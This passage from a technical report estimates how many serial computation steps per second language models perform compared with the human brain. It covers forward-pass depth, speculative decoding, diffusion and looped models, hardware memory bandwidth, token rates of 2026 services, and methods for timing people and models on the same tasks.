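### Why *N* × *L* is usually too high

The product *N* × *L* counts every layer of every pass, even if nothing later depends on what that layer did. Filler tokens are the clearest example. Li, Liu and colleagues mention an experiment in which a model wrote a row of dots as long as the reasoning the problem called for, and did no better than when it answered at once. The dots are known in advance, so the model could process them all in one pass. In a 62-layer model, 300 dots have a serial depth of 62 layers, not 18,600. Filler can still allow more parallel work, as the count to 300 did for Gemini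 3 Pro.

Repeating the question or an earlier result adds little for a similar reason, because later tokens could have attended to the original instead.

Other tokens do useful work that didn't have to happen in order. Svete and Sabharwal (2025), in *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models*, give the example of an arithmetic expression that takes a model eleven steps if it works out one value at a time, but only three if it works out the independent parts in parallel. A model using ordinary chain of thought has to write all eleven steps in a row, a limitation Svete and Sabharwal call the "sequentiality bottleneck".

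One step of reasoning may also take several tokens to write. If a model lists the order of all five cups after each swap, with one letter per token, 64 swaps take 320 tokens. The studies of layer use found that not every layer in a pass adds a useful serial step.

A better estimate multiplies the number of tokens on the longest dependent chain by the number of layers each token needs in sequence. Suppose a 62-layer model writes 1,000 tokens, of which 600 are filler or repetition. The other 400 form four independent chains of 100 tokens each, and each token needs 20 layers in sequence. The useful depth is then 100 × 20 = 2,000 layers, about 3% of the 62,000 that *N* × *L* gives. These numbers are invented. For a real answer, both the chain length and the number of layers would be hard to measure, because someone would have to work out which tokens depended on which and how many layers it took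 to produce each one.

### When one token is not one pass

The formula *N* × *L* also assumes that the model runs one pass per token. Several methods break this rule, in both directions.

In speculative decoding, a method that takes little compute, often a smaller model, drafts several tokens ahead, and the main model checks them together in one forward pass. The main model keeps the drafted tokens before the first one it rejects. If the small model drafts four tokens and the main model accepts them all, the serial chain contains four passes through the small model and one through the main model. The two should be counted separately because a layer of the small model does less computation. Speculative decoding saves passes through the main model only where the text is easy to predict, so the tokens it speeds up are mostly ones that didn't need the main model's full depth.

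Looped models run some of their layers several times before they choose a token. Merrill and Sabharwal describe a general design with *s* layers at the start, *r* layers that run *d* times, and *t* layers at the end, so one pass has a depth of *s* + *rd* + *t*. One such model, with *s* = 17, *r* = 2 and *t* = 1, checks whether a route connects two points in a network. Each repetition doubles the length of the routes it has covered, so a network of 1,024 points needs ten repetitions and 17 + 2 × 10 + 1 = 38 layers. The model also needs 1,024<sup>3</sup> (more than a billion) blank tokens as working space. *Looped Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains that blank tokens determine how much a model can store in parallel, while loops determine how many successive steps it can take.

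About log<sub>2</sub> *n* loops are enough to solve this problem, but the same number of written tokens almost certainly isn't. A loop passes on the full hidden states, while a token passes on so few bits that a wide circuit can try every possible sequence of that many tokens. *Looped World Models* (2026) mentions practical versions, including Ouro (a set of looped language models that went through all the usual stages of training) and models that can run extra loops when they answer. Some designs vary the number of loops from token to token, so the count should include only the loops the model actually ran.

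Latent reasoning adds passes that produce no text. In a method called Coconut, which *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes formally, the final hidden state becomes the next input without the model choosing a token. Each latent step is a full pass through *L* layers, so counting only the visible tokens underestimates the number of serial steps. If a model computes several latent steps in parallel, they count as one.

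Text diffusion models start with a row of blanks and fill in many of them per pass, in any order. The number of passes determines how many serial steps generation adds, whatever the length of the text.

The table compares these methods for an imaginary 60-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens. All the settings are made up.

| Method | Setting | Longest possible chain, in layers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generation | One pass per token | 1,000 × 60 = 60,000 |
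| Speculative decoding | A 6-layer model guesses four tokens at a time, all correctly | 250 × (4 × 6 + 60) = 21,000 |
| Looped layers | 40 of the 60 layers run three times | 1,000 × (20 + 3 × 40) = 140,000 |
| Latent reasoning | 200 latent steps come before the text | 1,200 × 60 = 72,000 |
| Text diffusion | 50 passes fill in the whole text | 50 × 60 = 3,000 |

Researchers disagree about whether the passes in text diffusion add useful depth. Liu and colleagues proved that if each pass of a diffusion model is limited to TC<sup>0</sup>, the whole model is too, even with infinitely many passes. They also cite a diffusion language model that predicted text about as well with 32 passes as with 1,024. But Svete and Sabharwal proved that a diffusion model can solve every problem that a transformer can solve with a chain of thought, and that about log *n* passes are enough for all problems that are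 regular languages, such as tracking cups.

The two results rest on different assumptions. Svete and Sabharwal show that a negative result follows if the model fills in blanks at random and predicts every one perfectly. The blank for the final answer will sometimes come up first, so the model must be able to get the answer right in one pass, without intermediate results. Their own model chooses which blanks to fill, so it can begin with easy intermediate results and use them in the next pass. It can also change what it has already written. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't cover models with a different training objective, or problems where the complexity of the output grows. So 50 passes can add depth, but only if the model fills in the blanks in a useful order.

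## Measuring how long a forward pass takes

A model that generates 50 tokens a second spends 20 milliseconds on each forward pass, although the pass may contain only a few hundred sequential matrix multiplications. Much of the time goes to fetching numbers from memory, starting operations and exchanging results with other chips.

### From a clock cycle to a token

Erdil's *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* gives these delays for the A100, an older NVIDIA chip that runs at 1.41 billion cycles a second. Accessing the L1 cache, a small memory next to the arithmetic units, takes about 30 cycles, and accessing the larger L2 cache takes 200 to 350. The chip also needs time to set up each operation. As a result, even the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, and one big enough to keep most of the arithmetic units busy takes about 100 microseconds.

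| Event on an A100 | Clock cycles | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One tick of the clock | 1 | 0.7 nanoseconds |
| Access to the L1 cache | about 30 | 21 nanoseconds |
| Access to the L2 cache | 200–350 | 140–250 nanoseconds |
| Smallest matrix multiplication | about 6,300 | 4.5 microseconds |
| Efficient matrix multiplication | about 140,000 | 100 microseconds |
| 200 efficient multiplications in a row | about 28 million | 20 milliseconds |

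The last row is Erdil's estimate for one token. He assumed a model with 100 layers and two multiplications in a row per layer. At 100 microseconds each, the 200 multiplications take 20 milliseconds, so the model writes 50 tokens a second. Two per layer is a low count, because it assumes attention runs alongside the feedforward part. At the same speed, Gemma 3 27B's chain of 373 multiplications would take 37 milliseconds, or 27 tokens a second.

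The same calculation with 4.5 microseconds per multiplication gives 0.9 milliseconds per pass, or about 1,100 tokens a second. Erdil's limit of 50 therefore depends on using the chip efficiently.

An A100 can do at most 312 trillion operations a second, or 31 billion in 100 microseconds. Gemma's feedforward part needs only about 231 million operations to expand one token's list from 5,376 numbers to 21,504. The chip would have to do this for about 135 tokens at once to stay fully busy for 100 microseconds. One user's answer supplies only one token at a time, so the rest have to come from other users. Erdil's 50 tokens a second is a reasonable estimate for a chip that many people share, but it isn't a physical limit on how fast one person's answer can appear.

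Some services were already well past 50 tokens a second in 2024. In July, the programmer Simon Willison, who keeps a public log of fast AI services, recorded 330 tokens a second for a 70-billion-parameter model from Groq, a chip company. In August, Cerebras, whose chips are each the size of a whole silicon wafer, offered an 8-billion-parameter model at 1,800 tokens a second.

### Reading the weights

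An A100 couldn't run a large model at 1,100 tokens a second either, because it can't read the model's weights fast enough. The weights are the parameters used in the matrix multiplications, and they are far too big for the caches. A GPU, the type of chip that runs most language models, keeps them in separate memory chips next to the processor. For each new token, it has to read every weight the model uses at least once. The fastest possible rate for a single user is therefore

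tokens per second = memory bandwidth / size of the weights,

where the bandwidth is the number of bytes the chip can read per second. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) uses this formula to explain why one GPU can't give a user more than a few tens of tokens a second from a 70-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per weight.

*Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) works through a smaller case. A model with 7 billion parameters at 2 bytes each takes up 14 gigabytes. An A100 reads 2,039 gigabytes a second, so reading the weights once takes about 7 milliseconds, which allows about 145 tokens a second. Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition, and the A100 can do all 14 billion operations in 0.045 milliseconds, so its arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time.

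The same formula gives Gemma 3 27B at most 38 tokens a second on one A100, because its weights take up 54 gigabytes at 16 bits. Just reading the weights for the expansion from 5,376 numbers to 21,504 takes 113 microseconds, about 25 times as long as the smallest multiplication.

Reading the weights and doing the arithmetic can overlap, so *LazyWeights* (2026) estimates the time for a pass as roughly the longer of the two. If the weights don't fit in memory, the time to fetch the rest from storage is added. Real programs also don't reach the full bandwidth. Those tested in *LazyWeights*, on a small NVIDIA computer for use outside data centres, achieved 40 to 64% of it.

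Engineers can raise the limit by storing each weight in fewer bits, since a 4-bit weight takes a quarter as long to read as a 16-bit one. They can also spread the weights over several chips that read in parallel. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, which also leaves less to read. Phones have much less bandwidth. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* estimates that a phone that reads 77 gigabytes a second can run an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits no faster than about 19 tokens a second, which is close to what the best current phones achieve.

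A forward pass reads the stored keys and values of earlier tokens as well as the weights, so each token usually takes longer as the text grows.

### Starting operations and passing results between chips

A GPU normally runs each operation, or small group of operations, as a separate program called a kernel. Generating one token may take thousands of kernels, run one after another. Each kernel takes time to start and finish, and writes its results to memory for the next one to read. This overhead is a small part of a 20-millisecond pass but a large part of a 1-millisecond pass.

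Shan, Nishball and Quilici (2026), in *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?*, show how large the effect can be. They tested GLM-5, a model with 744 billion parameters, on a server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs that together can read 64,000 gigabytes a second. At 8 bits per weight, the model has to read about 42 gigabytes for each token, which limits it to about 1,500 tokens a second, but the best result with conventional software at 8 bits was 136 tokens a second.

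Software called TileRT raised this to 494, about a third of the limit, by combining the whole pass into one long-running kernel. Different parts of the chip load weights, do arithmetic and communicate at the same time, and results pass to the next step without going through main memory. Shan and colleagues add that memory bandwidth grows two- to threefold with each generation of GPUs, but the delay before the first byte arrives has not improved.

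Spreading a model over several chips speeds up reading the weights from memory but adds communication between the chips. If the chips split a matrix multiplication so that each produces part of every sum, they have to combine the parts before the next step can begin. Suppose a model has 100 layers and the chips combine their results twice in each. If each exchange takes 10 microseconds, the exchanges add 2 milliseconds per pass, and the model can't generate more than 500 tokens a second. At 200 nanoseconds each, the exchanges add only 0.04 milliseconds.

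*LIMINAL* (2025) modelled delays between chips over this range for Llama 3 405B. With the memory GPUs had at the time, a system of 128 chips was faster than one with far fewer, even when communication between chips was slow, because reading the weights took so long. With about ten times the memory bandwidth, the delay between chips became one of the main limits on speed.

Chips designed for fast answers have that bandwidth because they keep the weights in SRAM, memory built into the processor. According to Shan and colleagues, a Cerebras wafer has 44 gigabytes of SRAM and can read 21 million gigabytes a second. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters, which take up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits each, so it would need at least 12 wafers. Each token goes through the wafers in turn, so even if the model used all its weights for every token, reading them would take only 24 microseconds. Cerebras runs Kimi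 K2.6 at 981 tokens a second, or about 1,000 microseconds per token, so most of that time must go to something other than reading the weights.

For its own fast system, Groq 3 LPX, NVIDIA focused on speeding up communication between chips. When chips exchange small amounts of data, setting up the transfer takes longer than sending the data. The software therefore plans every transfer in advance, down to the clock cycle, so the chips never have to negotiate a connection. The chips also start sending a result as soon as 320 bytes of it are ready.

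### Serving many users in one pass

Once a chip has read a weight, it can apply that weight to many users' tokens. Processing several requests together in this way is called batching. *SiFAR* (2026) notes that most systems use batching, which makes the wait for each token longer but produces more tokens in total.

In the 7-billion-parameter example, a pass spends 7 milliseconds reading the weights and 0.045 milliseconds on arithmetic for each user. Ideally, about 150 users could share the pass before the arithmetic took longer than the reading. Each would still get about 145 tokens a second, and the chip would produce about 22,000 a second in total. With 300 users, the arithmetic would take 13.5 milliseconds, so each user would get only 74 tokens a second, while the chip's total would stay at 22,000.

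In practice, answers slow down well before that point. The chip has to read each user's keys and values separately, and in a model that uses only some of its parameters per token, different users' tokens need different weights. In one set-up that Shan and colleagues measured, raising the speed for each user about tenfold, from about 25 to 260 tokens a second, cut the total output per GPU to about a thirtieth, from about 5,900 tokens a second to 200.

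Providers have a financial reason not to run models as fast as the hardware allows. *Human-Less LLM Serving* gives 50 to 100 milliseconds per token as a typical target for interactive services. That is 10 to 20 tokens a second, which is fast enough to keep up with most people's reading.

### Token rates in late 2026

In ordinary service, the leading models mentioned earlier write roughly 50 to 100 tokens a second for each user. Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 47 tokens a second for the OpenAI model of that name, close to Claude Opus 5's 52.8. Smaller or cheaper models can be faster. In an Artificial Analysis test cited by Cerebras, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote 181 tokens a second, compared with around 60 for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

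These rates depend on the provider as well as the model. In May, the cloud company CoreWeave (2026) published Artificial Analysis' measurements of Kimi K2.6 at 11 providers. The fastest, CoreWeave itself, generated 205 tokens a second, and the slowest generated 22. The model has the same number of layers at every provider, so the ninefold difference comes from the hardware, the software, the batch size and, at some providers, the number of bits per weight.

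OpenAI and Anthropic also sell faster service at a higher price. Anthropic's *Fast mode* offers up to 2.5 times the usual output rate from the same model, which would bring Claude Opus 5 to about 130 tokens a second. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* offers the same speedup for GPT-5.6 Sol and guarantees more than 80 tokens a second 99% of the time. Neither company explains how it gets the extra speed, but smaller batches would be one way.

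OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced speeds of up to 750 tokens a second for GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips, up to 14 times the standard rate. A later version for GPT-6 Astra runs on more common hardware, NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, at up to eight times the standard rate (Harris, 2026, *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*). That is up to about 375 tokens a second if the standard rate is the 47 that Vercel gives. OpenAI widened access to Ultrafast in November, when it released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

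The table lists some of the fastest results, with the details needed to interpret them. Most companies leave out at least one of these details.

| Model and hardware | Tokens per second for one user | Parameters | Batch size | Speculative decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 on eight B200 GPUs with TileRT | 340–494 | 744 billion | 1 | Not stated |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras | up to 750 | Secret | Not stated | Not stated |
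| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras | 981 | 1 trillion | Not stated | Yes |
| Gemma 4 on Groq 3 LPX | 3,382–4,767 | 31 billion | Not stated | Not stated |
| Llama 3.1 8B on a Taalas chip | 17,000 | 8 billion | Not stated | Not stated |

Artificial Analysis measured the Kimi K2.6 rate on 6 May 2026. Cerebras gave Artificial Analysis private access for the test (Cerebras, 2026), so ordinary customers may not get the same speed.

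The range for Gemma 4 covers three measurements. Artificial Analysis found a median of 3,382 tokens a second with 10,000 tokens of input and 3,431 with 100,000, so the longer input didn't slow the model down on this system. NVIDIA's own test, on coding questions, gave a median of 4,767. If NVIDIA used speculative decoding, that would explain the higher rate, because code is often easy to predict. The two organizations may also have counted tokens differently, since Artificial Analysis counts every model's output with the same standard tokenizer rather than the model's own.

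Taalas, a Canadian company, gets its 17,000 tokens a second by building one model into the chip. The model is small and dates from 2024, and Taalas stores its weights at only 3 or 6 bits each, so we can infer little from this rate about how fast a leading model could run.

### How to measure a pass

Timing starts with two separate quantities. The time to first token runs from sending the question to receiving the first token of the answer. The time per output token is the average gap between tokens after that. If an answer has *N* tokens, there are *N* − 1 gaps, so

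time per output token = (arrival of last token − arrival of first token) / (*N* − 1).

Dividing the length of an answer by the total wait can give a badly misleading rate, because the wait includes time spent reading the question and reasoning about it. In the Kimi K2.6 test, Cerebras took 5.6 seconds to read a question of 10,000 tokens, reason about it and write an answer of 500 tokens. That works out to 89 tokens a second, but the model was writing 981 tokens a second, so the answer took about half a second and reading and reasoning took the rest.

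The distinction also matters when someone pays for speed. Anthropic's fast mode mainly increases tokens per second rather than shortening the time to first token, according to Anthropic's *快速模式*, a Chinese version of its guide. With a reasoning model, though, a higher token rate also shortens the part of the wait spent writing hidden tokens. Measurements of such a model should include hidden tokens, if the provider reports them, and use the model's own tokens instead of a standard substitute.

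Some of the time in a long job is spent on things other than forward passes. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) reports that Ultrafast finished a set of office tasks 5.6 times as fast as the standard service, which is less than the 14-fold increase in token rate. If the token rate really was 14 times as high and both versions wrote equally long texts, about 12% of the original time went to things that Ultrafast didn't speed up, such as running other programs. It's better to time a pass using a long answer that the model writes without stopping to use tools.

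The next step is to count the forward passes. If each pass yields one token, the time per output token is also the time per pass. With speculative decoding, the time per pass is the time per token multiplied by the average number of tokens produced per pass. For example, if Kimi K2.6 produced an average of three tokens per pass (an invented figure), its 981 tokens a second would come from 327 passes of about 3 milliseconds each. That time would include drafting as well as the main model's computation.

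A diffusion model's token rate alone doesn't show how long a forward pass takes, because the model fills in many tokens per pass. Willison received 2,409 tokens from Google's DiffusionGemma in 4.4 seconds, or about one every 2 milliseconds, but each pass could take far longer than that.

Someone who runs the model on their own hardware can time every pass directly. They can find the system's fastest pass by setting the batch size to one and keeping the text short, then repeat the test with more users and longer texts. Each result should be the median of many runs, because a single run may happen while the system is busy. It should be reported with the date, the hardware and the number of bits per weight.

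Users of a closed service can often work out a minimum average time per pass from the output speed, even though they can't see the passes. With ordinary generation or speculative decoding, every pass of the main model yields at least one token. A service that generates 100 tokens a second for a user therefore completes at most 100 passes a second for that user, so each pass takes at least 10 milliseconds on average. This minimum doesn't hold if the model also runs passes that produce no text, as in latent reasoning, or if the provider leaves hidden tokens out of the count.

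## Calculating serial steps per second on both sides

A model's serial rate is the number of serial steps in one forward pass multiplied by the number of passes per second. The brain's serial rate is one divided by the duration of a step in seconds. The rates and ratios below were calculated for this report from published counts and timings.

The example model is Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. We assume two speeds: 50 forward passes a second, which is typical of an ordinary service, and 1,000, which represents fast special-purpose hardware. Gemma couldn't reach 50 on a single A100 at 16 bits per weight, so the lower speed assumes a better chip or fewer bits per weight. For the brain, Thorpe and Gautrais allow 5 to 10 milliseconds for each stage of neurons in the cortex, which gives 100 to 200 stages a second.

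### Layers and neuron stages

At 50 passes a second, the model completes 62 × 50 = 3,100 layers a second. That is 15.5 times the brain's rate if the brain completes 200 neuron stages a second, and 31 times if it completes 100. At 1,000 passes a second, the model completes 62,000 layers a second, which is 310 to 620 times the brain's rate.

Comparing a layer to a neuron stage is reasonable, since both combine many signals in parallel and pass on the result. But a layer contains six matrix multiplications in a row, while the simplest model of a neuron computes one weighted sum. A matrix multiplication is many weighted sums done in parallel, so its serial equivalent in the brain would be one such neuron. Gemma runs 373 matrix multiplications per pass, or 18,650 per second at 50 passes per second, which is 93 to 187 times the brain's rate.

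Real neurons do more than compute a weighted sum. The artificial network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained to imitate one cortical neuron needed five to eight layers. If each neuron stage counts as that many layers, the brain completes 500 to 1,600 layers a second, and the model's lead at 50 passes a second shrinks to a factor of 2 to 6.

This small lead depends on using "layer" in two senses. A layer in the imitation network is one round of weighted sums followed by a simple function, so it corresponds to one of Gemma's matrix multiplications, not to a whole transformer layer. On that basis, the ratio is 18,650 divided by 500 to 1,600, or 12 to 37, which is close to the original 15.5 to 31.

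The number of layers per neuron is also uncertain. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* uses a network with four layers for the same purpose, because the original network's performance was already close to its best with four. Four layers per neuron would raise the last ratio to between 23 and 47.

The network that Spieler and colleagues built updates once per millisecond, so counting its updates as serial steps gives 1,000 per second. Gemma's 3,100 layers per second are only about three times as many. If the network updated every 0.2 milliseconds, the time resolution in *Parallel functional architectures*, it would make 5,000 updates per second, and the brain would count as faster than Gemma. The neuron itself would be no faster, so a simulation's time step is a poor unit for this comparison.

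### Single arithmetic operations

The rules that Brown-Cohen and colleagues use to count a model's elementary operations also work for a simple model of a neuron. Gemma takes up to 11,662 steps per pass, or up to 583,100 steps a second at 50 passes a second.

Suppose a neuron has 10,000 inputs, as in the simulation by Beniaguev and colleagues, whose input was equivalent to 8,000 synapses that push the cell towards firing and 2,000 that hold it back. Multiplying and adding take 15 steps, as in the earlier count, and checking whether the total reaches the firing threshold takes 1 more. At 16 steps per neuron stage, the brain completes 1,600 to 3,200 steps a second, which makes the model about 180 to 360 times faster.

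A more realistic model of a neuron takes more steps. The four-layer network in *Parallel functional architectures* has 31 million parameters, nearly all of them in the 40 filters of its first layer, so each filter adds up about 775,000 weighted inputs. By the same rules, the first layer takes 22 steps: 1 to multiply, 20 to add and 1 for the simple function that follows. Each of the other three layers combines 40 numbers, which takes 8 steps, and the final output with its threshold takes another 8. The total is 22 + 3 × 8 + 8 = 54 steps, which lowers the ratio to between 54 and 108.

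Even that may overstate the brain's serial speed, because the filters take in 350 milliseconds of past input, and a real cell can process most of it before the current stage begins.

Gemma needs about 4,968 of Redwood Research's more powerful gates per pass. The simple neuron needs 14 instead of 16, because the multiplications share a gate with the first additions and the threshold check shares one with the last additions. The ratio is then between 89 and 177, about half of what the simpler gates give.

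### Tokens and deliberate mental steps

Tokens are the natural unit for comparing a model's written reasoning with deliberate human thought. Zheng and Meister (2024) ask why people can think about only one thing at a time. If deliberate thought works this way, it forms a single chain, as a model's tokens do. A human step could last anywhere from 50 milliseconds, the cycle time of a cognitive architecture, to about 300 milliseconds for a conscious link in the chain. That gives 20 to 3.3 steps a second, so a model that writes 50 tokens a second is 2.5 to 15 times as fast.

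But one token is often only part of a thought. A model that writes "4 + 2 = 6, and 6 is larger than 5" uses roughly a dozen tokens for the two mental operations in Sackur and Dehaene's experiment. At six tokens per operation, it completes about 8 operations a second, between 0.4 and 2.5 times the human rate. It could also do both operations in one pass without writing them out, which would be much faster.

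Zheng and Meister measure information rather than steps. They put human behaviour at about 10 bits a second, although the senses take in about a billion. At up to 17 bits per token, a model producing 50 tokens a second could convey up to 850 bits a second, or 85 times the human figure. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because 850 is a ceiling that assumes every token is equally likely, while 10 is an estimate of what people achieve in practice. Real text is far more predictable than the ceiling assumes.

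People are faster than chat models if the unit is large enough, such as a whole exchange. *Ultra Instinct* (2025) reports that chat models took about half a second to start a reply, and small ones somewhat less, which it describes as one to two responses a second. It puts natural human conversation at five to ten, making people 2.5 to 10 times faster by this measure. That delay matters for voice assistants, but it covers only the start of a reply. Once a model starts writing, it produces words much faster than anyone speaks.

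### The results side by side

The table gives the model's rates at 50 passes a second. Its last column shows how each ratio changes at 1,000.

| Model's step | Brain's step | Model, steps per second | Brain, steps per second | Ratio at 50 passes | Ratio at 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock cycle | Spike | 1 billion | 100 | 10 million | 10 million |
| Arithmetic operation | Arithmetic operation, simple neuron | 583,100 | 1,600–3,200 | 180–360 | 3,600–7,300 |
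| Arithmetic operation | Arithmetic operation, realistic neuron | 583,100 | 5,400–10,800 | 54–108 | 1,080–2,160 |
| Matrix multiplication | Layer of a network that imitates a neuron | 18,650 | 500–1,600 | 12–37 | 230–750 |
| Layer | Neuron stage | 3,100 | 100–200 | 15.5–31 | 310–620 |
| Layer | Layer of a network that imitates a neuron | 3,100 | 500–1,600 | 2–6 | 39–124 |
| Token | Deliberate mental step | 50 | 3.3–20 | 2.5–15 | 50–300 |
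| Token | Neuron stage | 50 | 100–200 | 0.25–0.5 | 5–10 |
| Start of a reply | Turn in a conversation | 1–2 | 5–10 | 0.1–0.4 | Depends on the wait, not the pass rate |

The first row doesn't change with the number of passes. A chip that runs the model 20 times faster at the same clock rate gets the same score, which suggests that the row doesn't measure the model's speed.

### A small unit for the machine, a large one for the brain

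The first row shows the most common mistake in these comparisons. *Neural Networks, Artificial Intelligence and the Computational Brain* (2021), for example, gives processing speeds of 100 hertz (cycles per second) for the brain and a billion hertz for a computer. It then says that the brain can perceive something in under 100 milliseconds, or about 10 processing steps. That works out to 100 steps a second, so the 100 hertz makes sense as a rate of neuron stages. But a neuron can combine thousands of inputs in one stage, while a computer can do perhaps one addition in a clock cycle.

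Counting the machine's steps in layers instead of clock cycles removes most of the gap. At 50 passes a second, a pass takes 20 million clock cycles, or about 320,000 per layer. Dividing the ten-million-fold ratio by 320,000 gives 31, the same as the ratio of layers per second to neuron stages per second when a stage takes 10 milliseconds.

In the earlier formula, *f* / (*k* × *r*), this means setting *k*, the number of consecutive operations that replace one spike, to about 320,000 instead of 1. Yudkowsky and Soares set *k* to 1,000 for circuits designed for the job, while the 320,000 is for a language model on an ordinary service.

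Mismatched units can also make the brain look too fast. Each of the model's tokens takes 62 layers in sequence, so a token is a much larger unit than a neuron stage. Comparing 50 tokens a second with 100 to 200 neuron stages a second would therefore wrongly suggest that the brain is two to four times faster.

The general rule is simple. Suppose the ratio is *R* for one pair of units. If each of the model's steps contains *a* smaller steps and each of the brain's contains *b*, the ratio for the smaller unit is

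*R* × *a* / *b*.

If we count arithmetic operations instead of layers and neuron stages, each layer becomes about 188 steps (*a* = 11,662 / 62) and each neuron stage becomes 16 (*b* = 16). The ratio of 31 becomes 31 × 188 / 16, or about 364. Dividing only the model's layers into smaller steps leaves out *b* and gives about 5,800. The measurements in that calculation are correct, so making them more precise wouldn't fix the error.

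### Which assumption changes the answer most

The next table starts from the ratio of 31, which assumes 50 passes a second and 10 milliseconds per neuron stage. Each row changes one assumption.

| Change | New ratio | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| A neuron stage takes 5 milliseconds | 15.5 | 2-fold |
| Only half of the layers build on one another | 15.5 | 2-fold |
| A neuron stage counts as five to eight layers | 4–6 | 5- to 8-fold |
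| The brain completes 1,000 steps a second | 3.1 | 10-fold |
| The model runs 1,000 passes a second | 620 | 20-fold |
| Clock cycles replace layers, but only for the model | 10 million | 320,000-fold |

The rate of 1,000 steps a second comes from an AI chip engineer's comment on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*. He took a human reaction time of 300 milliseconds and subtracted the time signals spend travelling to the brain and out to a limb, which left 187 milliseconds. At 1,000 steps a second, that would allow 187 layers of neurons in a row. But one millisecond is close to the duration of a single spike, which leaves hardly any time for the next neuron to gather its inputs. At 5 to 10 milliseconds per stage, only 19 to 37 stages fit in that time.

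If the pair of units stays the same, changing the pass rate affects the comparison most. The pass rate is also the easiest number to measure, since it depends on the hardware and service used. Specifying the pass rate is therefore much more useful than referring only to "a language model".

Refining the counts makes much less difference. Shortening Gemma's text from its maximum length to 1,024 tokens lowers the arithmetic operations per pass from 11,662 to 11,522, or about 1%. The automatic count of 14,856 is 27% higher than 11,662. Giving the neuron 1,000 inputs instead of 10,000 reduces its steps from 16 to 12, which raises the ratio by a third.

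The choice of units matters far more. Even without the clock-cycle row and the two rows that favour the brain, the ratios at 50 passes range from 2 to 360. No single value in that range is correct, because the rows count different things. Counting arithmetic operations applies the same rules to both sides, but it requires a mathematical model of a neuron, and the choice of model alone changes the answer more than threefold. Comparing layers with neuron stages requires no such model, but the two correspond only loosely.

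### Steps can do very different amounts of work

None of the rows shows that a step in the model does as much work as a step in the brain, and a rough calculation suggests that the brain does far more in a neuron stage than Gemma does in a layer. Gemma uses each of its 27 billion parameters in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which comes to 54 billion operations per pass, or about 870 million per layer. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* cites an estimate that the brain does the equivalent of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. If so, it does 5 to 10 trillion in one neuron stage, roughly 6,000 to 11,000 times as many as Gemma does in a layer.

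The brain estimate is very uncertain, and much of the brain's activity goes into seeing, moving and keeping the body alive, whatever the person is thinking about. More arithmetic also doesn't always mean more progress on a problem. Still, a system that does thousands of times as much arithmetic in each step could easily need fewer steps.

Even among transformers, the same number of steps can represent very different amounts of work. At 50 passes a second, the tiny normalization procedures in DeepSeek-V4-Pro would account for 610,000 steps a second by Redwood's count, more than twice the rate for all of Gemma. Adding more of them would raise the model's serial rate without making it better at solving problems.

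A ratio of serial rates is best read as a break-even point. If the model completes 31 layers in the time the brain completes one neuron stage, it finishes a task first only if it needs fewer than 31 layers for each stage the brain needs. In the 150 milliseconds people take to recognise an animal in a photograph, a model running at 50 passes a second completes seven passes. Ignoring the time needed to process the photograph, the model would beat a person if its first token were the answer, but lose if it wrote a sentence of reasoning first.

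## Timing people and models on the same task

Timing a task from start to finish avoids having to count its serial steps, because the total time reflects both how many steps there were and how much each one accomplished.

Language models differ widely in how many tokens they use on the same task. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested ten models on interactive CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from programs. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest, used 319 thinking tokens per attempt. Kimi K3 used 24,015 and had a success rate of 32.0%. At the same serial speed of 50 tokens a second, GPT-6 Astra would think for about 6 seconds and Kimi K3 for about 8 minutes.

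### Setting up the comparison

Both people and the model should be able to do the tasks. H-ARC, a set of puzzles about patterns in coloured grids, would be a poor choice for DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) analyses data in which the model got 237 of 298 puzzles wrong. The time it takes to produce wrong answers is weak evidence of how quickly it can solve a puzzle.

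Comparing times alone ignores accuracy, which may differ even on tasks that both people and models can do. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for six sets of reasoning problems, on which people averaged 85.5% and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 97.2%. The gap was widest for relational reasoning, where people scored 72.1% and the model scored 94.2%. People did slightly better on arithmetic word problems.

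One solution is to find how long people need to match the model's accuracy. *MentisOculi* (2026) did this for visual puzzles by counting a person's answer only if it was correct and came within a time limit. With a limit of 5 to 10 seconds, people did about as well as Gemini 3. People are therefore faster at this level of accuracy if Gemini 3 takes more than 10 seconds per puzzle, and slower if it takes less than 5. However, the participants weren't working to these limits, and might have done better in 5 seconds if they had known to hurry.

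The answer key also needs checking. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, Arthur (2026) showed 120 people the beginning and end of short stories and asked which of two explanations fitted better. On the items that DeepSeek-R1 got wrong, people were right 47.8% of the time, slightly below chance. Those items may be unusually hard, but some may have debatable answers.

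Timing should start when the person or model receives the task and stop when the answer is complete. For a model, this includes any hidden reasoning. For a person, it includes reading, which can take up much of the total time. Arthur's items averaged only 33.5 words, yet differences in length accounted for about 45% of the variation in response time between items. A model can read all the words in a single pass, so tasks with a lot of text and little thinking favour it.

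Failed attempts take time too. Suppose a successful attempt takes time *s*, a failed one takes time *f*, and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*. On average there will be (1 − *p*)/*p* failures before the first success, so

time per success = *s* + *f* × (1 − *p*) / *p*.

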